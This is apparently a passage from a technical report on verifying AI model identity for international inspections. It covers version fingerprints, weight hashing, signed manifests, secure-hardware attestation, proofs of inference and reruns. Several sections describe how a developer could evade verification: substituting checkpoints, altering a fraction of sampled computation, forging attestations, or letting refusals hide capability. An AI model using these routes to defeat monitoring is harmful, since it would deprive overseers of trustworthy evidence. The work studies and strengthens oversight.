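| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o` | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | 7.2% | 223 |

Suppose the inspectors of Model X had recorded one such value and the developer's home state later obtained another. If value *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all replies, two randomly chosen replies match with probability Σ*pᵢ*², which cannot exceed the largest share. Two replies from those two months would therefore match at most 18.8% of the time for the steadiest name in the table, and at most 7.2% of the time for `gpt-4.1`. The two sides would learn almost nothing from a mismatch, because they should expect one even when they are using the same dated snapshot.

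The study therefore shows that the fingerprint is an unstable identifier, but not that OpenAI changed the weights. The researchers kept their own requests constant, so the variation must have come from OpenAI's side. OpenAI has not published exactly what determines a fingerprint's value, and different server software or hardware could produce different values for identical weights. That is far more likely than OpenAI having retrained its May 2024 snapshot 37 times in two months. Ristea and Mavroudis also treat the variation as noise from the serving infrastructure.

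The overlaps between names suggest that OpenAI served each snapshot from its own large and shifting pool of configurations. The alias `gpt-4o`, which OpenAI's documentation says pointed to the August 2024 snapshot, shared 121 of its 137 fingerprint values with that snapshot and none with the other two dated snapshots. These overlaps are not evidence about capability, because the researchers counted labels and did not score answers. OpenAI has marked the fingerprint field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API.

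### Changed behaviour and changed capability

A model's answers can change clearly without a change in its capability, and a 2023 dispute about GPT-4 shows how easily people confuse the two. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy when asked whether particular numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

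Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They noticed that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime, so the large fall in the score reflected a change in the default guess. The programming result had a similar explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those marks as errors without checking whether the code inside was correct.

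In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues used a balanced set of prime and composite numbers and found that accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June model being less likely to reason step by step when asked. This too was a change in how the model responded to a particular prompt, and another prompt might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor still considered the changes potentially harmful, since a program that relies on GPT-4's output can break when the format changes.

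If Model X starts refusing cyber tasks after an update, a finding about the deployed system may no longer hold, though one about the weights might. To check the finding about the weights, the inspectors would have to try new prompts, allow for changes in format and, if they can, remove the refusals. Statistical tests on a model's outputs can detect a change, but they cannot show whether the model has gained or lost an ability. A test that finds no change can also mislead, because a new version may refuse the same questions as the old one despite having become much better at answering them.

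### What providers disclose

Outsiders would need to investigate less if providers documented their changes. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, rates this documentation. It scores nine model developers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, and seven hosting services on a shorter list. The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37, with scores from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

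Eight of the nine companies publish release notes, but these record new models and prices more reliably than changes to existing models. Only two companies flag safety-relevant changes in their notes. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. Seven of the nine publish quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic even partly names the snapshot it tested, and no company lets outsiders match a reply to an evaluation.

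A single rater assigned all the scores, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score and whether the rater had treated similar cases alike, but did not independently rescore the companies. The exact totals and the ranking are therefore somewhat uncertain. The finding that no company supports matching is more reliable, because one counterexample would refute it and the researchers looked for one. This finding concerns only what the public can verify. A company may keep excellent internal records, and a low score is not evidence that it has misled anyone.

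Abraham and Bucknall propose specific triggers for disclosure and re-testing, but outsiders would also need permission to test. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere expressly forbids it. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, prohibit using their services to develop competing products, which might cover comparative testing. If the inspectors of Model X want to check a year later whether their finding still holds, the agreement they work under will have to give them a right to re-test that overrides such terms.

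## Hashing model weights and configuration

A digest still identifies the same file after a provider points the model name at new weights. The two sides of the Model X dispute can therefore use digests to agree on which files the inspectors tested.

### From a file to a digest

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and returns a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. SHA-256 splits the file into 64-byte blocks and keeps a 256-bit running value, which starts at a published constant. It mixes each block into this value in turn, and the value after the last block is the digest. The same file gives the same digest on every computer. If two files differ in a single bit, their running values differ from that block onwards, and so will about half the bits of their digests.

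Files vastly outnumber digests, so some files must share one, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. Building a second file to match a given digest would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Someone who can choose both files needs only about 2¹²⁸, because each new file could match any of the earlier ones. The lower figure applies to Model X, since the developer makes both the checkpoint it shows the inspectors and any checkpoint it might substitute. At a billion billion attempts a second, 2¹²⁸ attempts would still take about ten trillion years. In 2004, however, cryptographers learned to build pairs of inputs with the same digest under MD5, an older function, so a test record should state which function produced its digests.

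### Committing to a version before revealing it

A developer may want to commit to a specific version before it is ready to disclose anything about that version. The plain digest of a weights file reveals little, but anyone with a candidate file can check whether it matches. For example, an outsider could discover that a supposedly new model is an unaltered copy of an open one. Short texts are more exposed, because someone who sees the digest of a temperature setting can hash every plausible value until one matches.

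A salted commitment prevents this. The developer picks a long random number *r*, the salt, joins it to the file *m* and publishes

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. Without *r*, nobody can test a guess about *m*. To reveal the version later, the developer hands over *r* and *m*, and the inspectors recompute *c*. A different file will not produce the same *c*, and finding another salt and file that do would mean breaking the hash function.

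Suppose the developer commits to the release version of Model X in March, before the inspectors write their test questions. In June, it cannot present a version trained on those questions as the March version. But it could have made separate commitments to ten checkpoints in March and then open whichever one suits it. The inspectors should therefore accept only one commitment per declared release and keep their own dated copy of that commitment.

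The developer could also refuse to open the commitment. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposes that developers put a copy of the deployed system in escrow and commit to a schedule for revealing it. Tang suggests, for example, revealing it once public models are already ahead on every tracked risk. Inspectors in a live dispute could not wait that long, so their agreement would have to let them open the escrow early.

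### Checking a large model in pieces

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. Inspectors must read the whole file to check a single digest of it, but a Merkle tree lets them check one part without reading the rest.

The developer divides the file into pieces and hashes each one. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. It then joins the leaves in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until one hash, the root, remains. For four pieces with leaves *L*₁ to *L*₄,

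root = *H*( *H*(*L*₁ ‖ *L*₂) ‖ *H*(*L*₃ ‖ *L*₄) ).

To check the third piece against a root they already hold, the inspectors need the piece and two sibling hashes, *L*₄ and *H*(*L*₁ ‖ *L*₂). They hash the piece to get *L*₃, hash *L*₃ together with *L*₄, hash the result together with the other sibling, and compare the final hash with the root.

If the pieces are 64 MB each, the 140 GB file has 2,188 leaves, the last from a half-full piece. Each round of pairing roughly halves the number of hashes, so it takes 12 rounds to get from 2,188 hashes to one. Checking a piece therefore takes at most 12 sibling hashes. At 32 bytes each, they add only 384 bytes to the 64 MB that the inspectors have to read.

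The number of pieces inspectors should check depends on how much of the file they suspect has changed. If the developer has fine-tuned every layer since the test, nearly every piece will have changed, and checking one at random will probably reveal that. If the changes affect only 22 pieces, about 1% of the file, a random sample of 300 pieces has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only one piece has changed, a sample of that size has only a 14% chance of including it, and the inspectors would do better to check the whole file.

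Hashing all of a model's weights is fast. Duddu and He (2026) timed one SHA-256 pass over the weights of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, and each took about a minute. At the same rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would take under ten minutes. The main advantage of a hash tree is therefore that it lets inspectors check some pieces without the developer handing over the rest.

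### Different files, same model

A file's digest changes if any byte in the file changes, so two copies of the same model can have different digests. For example, if the developer ships the weights of Model X as 30 files and a hosting company repacks them into 15, the weights are the same but the file digests no longer match. Converting the weights to another file format also changes the digests, even if only the header differs.

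Reordering neurons also changes the file. In a simple layer, the input *x* passes through a first weight matrix *W*₁, a function σ acts on each neuron separately, and a second matrix *W*₂ combines the results:

*y* = *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*x*).

Let *P* be a matrix that shuffles the neurons. Replacing *W*₁ with *PW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*P*ᵀ leaves *y* the same because the two shuffles cancel. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a layer of a large model has thousands of neurons. In practice, the computer may add the numbers in a different order, so rounding can alter the last digits and occasionally change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. A person might shuffle neurons to disguise a copy, but some conversion tools also rearrange parts of a layer because the software that will run the model uses a different layout.

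Quantization changes the values of the weights. A 4-bit copy of Model X would be about 35 GB and have a different digest, although its score might be almost the same.

Both sides can agree to hash the weights in a canonical format rather than hash the stored files. They extract the tensors (the arrays of weights), sort them by name, write out each one's name, shape, number type and values in a fixed layout, and hash the result. Harmless changes such as repacking and format conversion then leave the digest unchanged, provided the rules also undo any renaming of tensors by the conversion tool.

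Ristea and Mavroudis describe reproducible builds, a practice in software distribution in which the same source code always produces a bit-for-bit identical program. If a host quantizes Model X with a published tool that is reproducible in the same way, the inspectors can run the tool on the weights they tested and compare the result with the host's file. A match shows that the host's 4-bit file came from those weights, but the inspectors would still have to test whether the 4-bit version scores the same.

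If the developer's home state objects that the deployed weights have a different digest, the inspectors have learned only that the bytes differ. They should ask which steps turned one file into the other and repeat those steps. This will not work if someone has trained the weights further or disguised them, in which case the inspectors need similarity tests.

### Same weights, different results

A matching weight digest can also mislead, because the score depends on the rest of the configuration too. The tokenizer, for example, turns text into the numbers that the model takes as input. If two words are swapped in its vocabulary, the model receives one whenever the user types the other. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software applies on top of the originals, can remove a model's refusals without changing the main file's digest. Duddu and He therefore measure the base model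 together with its adapter.

Two teams could use identical weights, prompts and tools and still reach opposite findings because their sampling settings differ. Suppose that at the critical step of an attack, Model X gives the right command a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.7. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely command, so the attack fails every time. If the software instead picks commands in proportion to their probabilities, and the testers allow ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

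Tang faced a related problem when SpaceXAI asked for help publishing its "For You" recommendation engine. Releasing only the running weights could have created a risk of fraud, Tang writes, and "would not even pin which system was released". A recommendation also depends on which posts the engine retrieves and how it filters them, so many engines could use the same weights. Tang's example of a better record is the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components with a hash for each. Frontier model releases have no equivalent.

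### What the record has to include

A digest of the weights identifies only the weights, so the record must also specify every other part of the configuration that could change the score. A manifest does this by listing every component with its digest or exact value.

| Entry | What the manifest should fix |
|---|---|
| Weights | Tensors in canonical format, numerical precision, any adapter |
| Tokenizer | Vocabulary, rules for splitting text, template that marks the turns of a conversation |
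| Code | Model code, serving software and scaffold, with their versions |
| Prompt | Exact text of the system prompt and the task instructions |
| Tools | Definition, code and permissions of each tool |
| Settings | Sampling rules, random seed, reasoning effort, and limits on input, output and attempts |
| Filters and routing, for a deployed system | Weights and cut-offs of each filter, routing rules, and a manifest for every model that may answer |

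Without the last row, a manifest for Claude Fable 5 would miss the second model that answers flagged requests.

The manifest is a file, so the inspectors can hash it and identify the whole configuration by one digest. They must use a fixed layout, since an extra space would change the digest. If two manifests have different digests, the parties can compare them line by line. In the Model X dispute, this comparison would show whether the weights, the tools or both had changed, and the parties could then run tests that vary only those components.

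Hashing the model weights and configuration is not enough to make a test repeatable. A web search may return different pages later, so the inspectors should save and hash the results returned during the test. They should also record the hardware, because different chips can round numbers differently. Even on one machine, a fixed seed does not guarantee the same output if the software adds numbers in a varying order. Tang therefore wants each published hash to support replay under deterministic inference, in which the software always performs the arithmetic in the same way. A later team could then rerun the test and compare the transcripts word for word.

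Developers will want to keep some entries confidential, such as the system prompt and the filters. They can replace each with a salted commitment and reveal one entry without revealing the others. Duddu and He assume that the owner of a private prompt publishes such a commitment, which others can then compare with the hash from the actual run. Duddu and He also use a small Merkle tree to report results to several parties at once. Each party sees its own result and a few sibling hashes, but learns nothing about the other parties' results.

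### Model signing and Replicate's versions

A manifest also needs a signature, because otherwise anyone could write a manifest in the developer's name. The signer computes the signature from the manifest using a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that the manifest has not changed since.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for hashing and signing model files, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The tool hashes every file in a bundle, which may include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. It lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model unchanged. A recipient recomputes the hashes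 and checks the signature. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to develop the format, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

OMS covers the first rows of the table better than the later ones. A developer could put its system prompt and tool definitions in the bundle, where they would be hashed like any other file, but the introduction to OMS does not mention them. It mentions a section reserved for annotations and describes plans to add the model version, training data sources, hardware and compliance details. OMS hashes individual files, so the hashes also stop matching if the weights are repacked.

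The format accepts several kinds of key, from company certificates to keys that signers issue to themselves. States that distrust each other should agree beforehand whose keys they will accept, because otherwise a valid signature won't establish who signed.

Signatures may also become insecure before the findings they support go out of date. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and described no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US National Security Agency wants operators of national security systems to adopt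 post-quantum methods sooner and to be able to swap algorithms.

If inspectors sign a manifest with an older signature method and someone later breaks that method, a forger could produce a rival manifest with a signature that looks just as valid. A post-quantum signature reduces this risk. So does giving each side a copy of the manifest's digest on the day of the test, because breaking the signature method would not change those copies.

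Replicate's content-hashed version identifiers are 64 characters long, the length of a SHA-256 digest in hexadecimal. Abraham and Bucknall argue that an evaluator who records one can later verify that the served version is bit-identical to the one tested. Recording only the model's name is not enough, because the model's `latest_version` changes whenever its author uploads a new one. Evaluators can use the full identifier to confirm that a version is unchanged, but not to find out what it contains, such as its numerical precision.

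Some services can also identify a model from its files. Civitai's *model versions* documentation describes a search that takes the SHA-256 digests of up to 100 files and returns the published versions they belong to. Inspectors who found an unlabelled model on a server could identify it this way, but only if it was an exact copy, because the search would return nothing for a file that differed by even one bit.

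### From the digest to the test

A digest identifies a file, but it does not show that anyone tested that file or that customers are using it. If the inspectors run Model X on their own computers, they can hash the files immediately before loading them and vouch that those were the files they tested. If the developer keeps the weights, it could sign an accurate manifest for its release checkpoint, run the inspectors' test on a weaker one, and later serve customers a third checkpoint.

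The same problem affects Replicate's identifiers and Tang's proposal to include a hash in every model name. The provider writes the name returned with each reply, and could attach the right hash to an answer from the wrong model. Evaluators who rely on Replicate's identifier must trust Replicate to run the version they asked for. Tang therefore pairs the hash with a complete record of the evaluation from inside secure hardware, which can attest to what it loaded.

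## Proving which model produced a result

To link a digest to their test or to today's service, the inspectors of Model X need evidence that the weights with that digest produced a given output from a given input. Special hardware can sign a record of what it ran, the developer can attach a mathematical proof to each output, or the two sides can rerun some of the work and compare the results.

### Attestation by secure hardware

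A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor with encrypted memory. Software outside it, including the machine's own operating system, should not be able to read or change what runs inside. The hardware hashes the code as it loads it and, on request, signs a statement containing the hash. This signed statement is an attestation. Duddu and He write it as

σ = Signₛₖ(*H*(code), *n*),

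where *sk* is a private key that the hardware protects and *n* is a random number that the inspectors have just chosen. Because the number is new each time, the developer cannot pass off an old statement as a current one. The inspectors check the signature with a public key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for, and compare the hash with the one they expected.

Inspectors can work out which hash to expect only if they have the code. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that an inspector given only a hash by the developer learns that something with that hash is running, but has to take the developer's word for what it does. Both sides should therefore have access to the testing software's code. The weights can stay secret, because the inspectors learn from the test what the model can do.

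*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete testing procedure along these lines. A TEE starts from a published software image, creates an encryption key and attests to both. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts its model so that only this TEE can read it, and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test code and the questions, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The TEE hashes everything it receives and runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the model and the test code from tampering with the rest of the system. It then releases a single overall score with a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. This statement goes into a public log.

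The developer later runs its service in a TEE too. Before serving any requests, that TEE fetches the audit statement from the log, hashes the weights the developer has loaded, and stops if the digests differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. If Model X worked this way, customers could show which checkpoint had answered them. But each statement covers only its own reply, and the developer could run a second service, without attestation, on a different checkpoint.

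Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. To save memory, they used a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), a summarisation test, and ToxicChat, which tests for toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the 16-bit model on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
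|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times for the extra cost over a GPU is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Most of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU, since the enclave cost only 2.2 times as much as the same number of processor cores outside one. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times with GPUs that support TEEs.

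Their procedure also lets a developer quantize its model inside a TEE, which signs a statement that the small file came from the large one. They suggest that the developer could then deploy the full model on the strength of an audit of the small one. For Model X this would be risky. In their own test, the 16-bit model's MMLU score was 7.5 percentage points higher, so a finding that the 4-bit version falls below a threshold might not hold for the version customers use. (The two set-ups also differed in context size, and with 500 questions a few of those points could be chance.)

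*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reported that Nvidia's H100 chips offered this protection only to models running on a single GPU, which excluded larger models. By 2026 the major cloud providers offered TEEs with GPU support, and Duddu and He considered it practical to run large models in them.

Physical access is a more serious worry. Researchers have found physical attacks on TEEs, some of them cheap, that have weakened trust in the hardware. Someone who extracts a chip's private key can sign a false statement that the chip ran a particular model. In the Model X dispute, the developer or its home state may own the building, which would give the party with the most to gain from a forged result the most unsupervised access to the machine. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design its version to withstand advanced physical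 attacks. Repeating the audit on chips from several manufacturers would make forgery harder, but it would also put the weights on more chips, and breaking any one of those chips could leak the weights.

Even with perfect hardware, a developer could run many audits and publish only the results it likes. Imamura therefore advises those who rely on audit certificates to say in advance which audit configuration they require. Inspectors could also require the trusted execution environment (TEE) to log every run it starts.

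Testers also need to try new prompts and tools, and perhaps fine-tune the model, to establish a finding about its weights. In this kind of procedure, however, a TEE runs code that both sides approved beforehand. Scher and Thiergart think TEEs could support more open-ended testing, but the two sides would have to agree in much more detail on what the testers may run and see.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

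With a cryptographic proof, the inspectors do not have to trust the developer's hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights once. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

These proofs rely on random checks that take much less work than the original computation. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying two large matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. The inspectors pick a random vector *r* and test whether

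*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 300 million multiplications, whereas computing *AB* in the ordinary way takes a trillion. If the arithmetic is modulo a large prime *p* and *C* has even one wrong entry, the test misses the error with probability at most 1/*p*. Real proof systems use more elaborate checks, also cover the model's other operations, and don't require the developer to hand over the matrices.

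Proving has become much faster in the past two years. Naci Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives a time of 803 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable. Each figure below is for one GPU, but the GPU types differ.

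| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens in one sequence | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 44 | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | 1,024 | 111 | Yes |

FlashProve's model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, is by far the largest. Maverick is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. It uses about 16 billion, so it needs less computation per token than Qwen2.5-32B.

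Proving is still far slower than running the model. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary deployment takes to read the same input. That is a lot of computing time to add to every customer reply, but a capability test is much smaller. If Model X had 32 billion parameters and the cyber test produced 2,500 transcripts of 4,096 tokens each, Sable would need about 64 hours on one GPU to prove them all. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents a proof, this would cost $160.

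Transcript length is a harder limit. Sable ran out of GPU memory on a sequence of 32,000 tokens, and an agent trying to break into a network may need many more. Sable is also unsuitable for closed models, because each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and roughly 20,000 proofs would reveal them.

Sable proves every token of an answer, including the random sampling and where the answer stops. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the input, and FlashProve does not check sampling. The missing sampling check would matter for Model X if the attack succeeded only when the software sampled a less likely command.

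Some methods are faster but prove less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along one path through the network. In the same paper's measurements, zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a complete proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. But the faster method checks only the chosen path, and its proofs include the weights along that path, so a developer with secret weights would be reluctant to use it often.

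A complete proof may also concern a slightly different model from the one in use. Language models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. Cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers, so Sable and FlashProve both convert the model into an integer version. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the most likely next token in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Test scores may change much less. For two newer Qwen models, Sable's integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU.

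Song objects that providers do not serve these integer versions. Solberg answers that they should, and Sable comes with software to serve them. If the developer of Model X keeps serving the floating-point version, a proof about the integer version identifies only the model that took the test. The inspectors would then have to run both versions on the cyber test and compare the scores.

### Rerunning the work

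The two sides could also repeat some of the computation on equipment they both trust. This requires the weights, the full input and the random seed. Customers of a closed model never get these, as Song points out, but inspectors could use them inside a secured room.

A rerun may not match the original result even if the developer is honest. A computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

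A GPU divides the long sums in a language model among many processing units and then combines their partial results. The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software, the number of chips that share the model and the number of requests that the server handles at once. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total. If that changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses, everything it writes afterwards may be different. Model X might therefore break into the network when it runs on one machine and fail when it runs on another, even with the same weights.

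In a draft, Cankaya proposes getting exact matches by recording whatever determines the order of the additions. This includes the chip type, the weights in their deployed format, the way the developer splits the model across chips, the software versions, and the batch size (how many requests the server processes together) at each step. Only the batch size changes while the service is running. Software can use this record to reproduce the original order, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small model, with an emulator that is not yet optimised for speed.

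Other methods allow for small differences. DiFR, which Cankaya's draft also describes, feeds a recorded transcript through the model in one pass instead of regenerating it token by token. The model gets the recorded text at every position, so one early difference cannot make the rest diverge. Inspectors can set a tolerance for this kind of check by rerunning honest work under varied conditions, measuring how much the numbers change, and choosing a limit that honest runs almost never exceed. The check then detects a substitute model only if its numbers differ from the real model's by more than that limit. DiFR is sensitive enough to detect that a host has quantized the model.

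Song requires the developer to commit in advance to a maximum rounding error for each type of operation. The check recomputes one block of the computation from the inputs that the server used and accepts the recorded output if it is within the permitted error. Because each block starts from recorded values, errors do not build up from layer to layer. In calibration runs on five models, the method wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication.

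Song puts these checks inside a zero-knowledge proof, which removes the need for an integer version and for access to the weights. Most of the results so far are for small models, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. The method checks a random sample of blocks instead of all of them. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, *k* random checks miss the error with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. The default setting uses σ = 0.5 and makes 105 checks in each of three groups. Keeping the same miss probability at σ = 0.1 takes 691 checks in each group and about 6.6 times as much work to prove.

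The default setting lets a developer replace almost half the computation, or almost half the tokens, without detection. Song chose it to catch providers that cut costs by routing requests to a cheaper model, which usually gets every block wrong. A developer that wants to hide a capability could alter only some blocks.

The same problem affects any capability test that inspectors check by sampling. Suppose Model X succeeded in 10 of 250 attempts, and the developer replaced those 10 with failures from a weaker checkpoint. If the inspectors rerun 25 randomly chosen attempts, they have about a 66% chance of including at least one replacement, so they would do better to rerun all 250. Sampling works better for the live service, where the inspectors mainly want to know which model most customers get. As with the pieces of a weights file, about 300 random checks would usually reveal a substitution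 that affects 1% of replies.

### Matching models under an agreement

Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to match one digest across training, evaluation and deployment. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) would hash the weights and code during the test and again in the live service, and inspectors would compare the signed digests. To link the model to its declared training, inspectors would rerun part of the training and compare the resulting weights with those in use. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility as "Medium" and estimated that the approach was one to four years away. They considered the problem solved in principle but were unsure whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough against a state.

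Scher and Thiergart also recognised that developers often change a model between outside testing and release, as OpenAI did with o1. If developers can't avoid this, Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure log of every change, which would let inspectors put a limit on how far the released version may depart from the tested one. Until the hardware is ready, inspectors could watch the developer run its tests, or repeat them through the public API. Intelligence agencies could look for signs that a country is using far more capable models than it has declared.

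The evaluation and deployment parts of this plan have advanced the most since then. TEEs now work with GPUs, and FlashProve can prove outputs of a model with 401 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. Proofs of training are further behind. The *zkLLMPoT* system (2026) takes 131 seconds to prove training on a 512-token sample with a 13-billion-parameter model, while developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens.

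Matching digests would establish which model the developer used in its declared runs, but the developer might also have a stronger checkpoint running elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into two main goals. To check declared work, inspectors verify that the models and outputs were produced as claimed and that the evaluation results are correct. To rule out undeclared work, they account for the use of known data centres and look for hidden ones. The Model X dispute currently concerns only declared work. If the home state admitted that the tested version was real but secretly used another, inspectors would need the second set of checks.

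Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence for these goals:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

In their view, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. It will probably be possible to circumvent the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. States could start on the other three much sooner, but interviews work only if staff cannot lie convincingly, and a whistleblower programme depends on someone coming forward.

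Cankaya's draft develops the network taps into a detailed design for rival states. The taps copy and hash all traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. Only the hashes leave the building, and the developer keeps the traffic or a way to reproduce it. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes, and the developer must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. These computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the model and report whether the output matches. The inspectors of Model X could use this to check whether the same weights reproduce traffic from both the day of their test and last week's service.

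The draft assumes that rival states will never trust the same chip, so it calls for at least three separate sets of computers: one that the developer's side trusts, one that the inspectors trust, and one from a third party. The computers release a result only if all the sets agree. Each side can also use fast commercial AI chips for the rerun without trusting them. A simple device that the side trusts gives the fast chip the inputs but not the output that the developer claims, so a rigged chip can't just return the claimed output.

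Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya's draft lists many open engineering questions. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. States would also have to agree on what to do when a rerun does not match. The cause could be cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Excusing every mismatch as a malfunction can let cheating go undetected, but false alarms could destroy the agreement if states treat every mismatch as a violation. The draft recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which errors are common, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, which it does not yet specify.

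## Checking a model's identity from its outputs

Secure hardware, cryptographic proofs and reruns all need the developer's help. If the developer of Model X refuses, the inspectors can still open an account, send prompts and compare the replies with reference replies they trust. Researchers have built many tests of this kind, mostly to catch resellers who advertise an expensive model and serve a cheap one. A reseller's customer can collect reference replies from the developer's official API, but the inspectors can't, because that API is the service in dispute. They need reference replies from weights they hold or from a record they made on the day of the capability test.

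### Comparing two sets of replies

A model that samples its words can give different replies to the same prompt, so one unfamiliar reply does not prove that the model is different. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares distributions of replies. The null hypothesis is that the reference's distribution, *P*, equals the service's distribution, *Q*, on the chosen prompts. The testers collect replies from both, compute a statistic that measures the difference between the two sets, and reject the null hypothesis if the statistic is larger than chance would explain.

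Their statistic counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

average agreement within the reference set + average agreement within the service set − 2 × average agreement between the sets.

Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two service replies also agree at 12, and a reference reply and a service reply agree at only 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If one model had written all the replies, the three averages would be about the same and the statistic would be close to zero.

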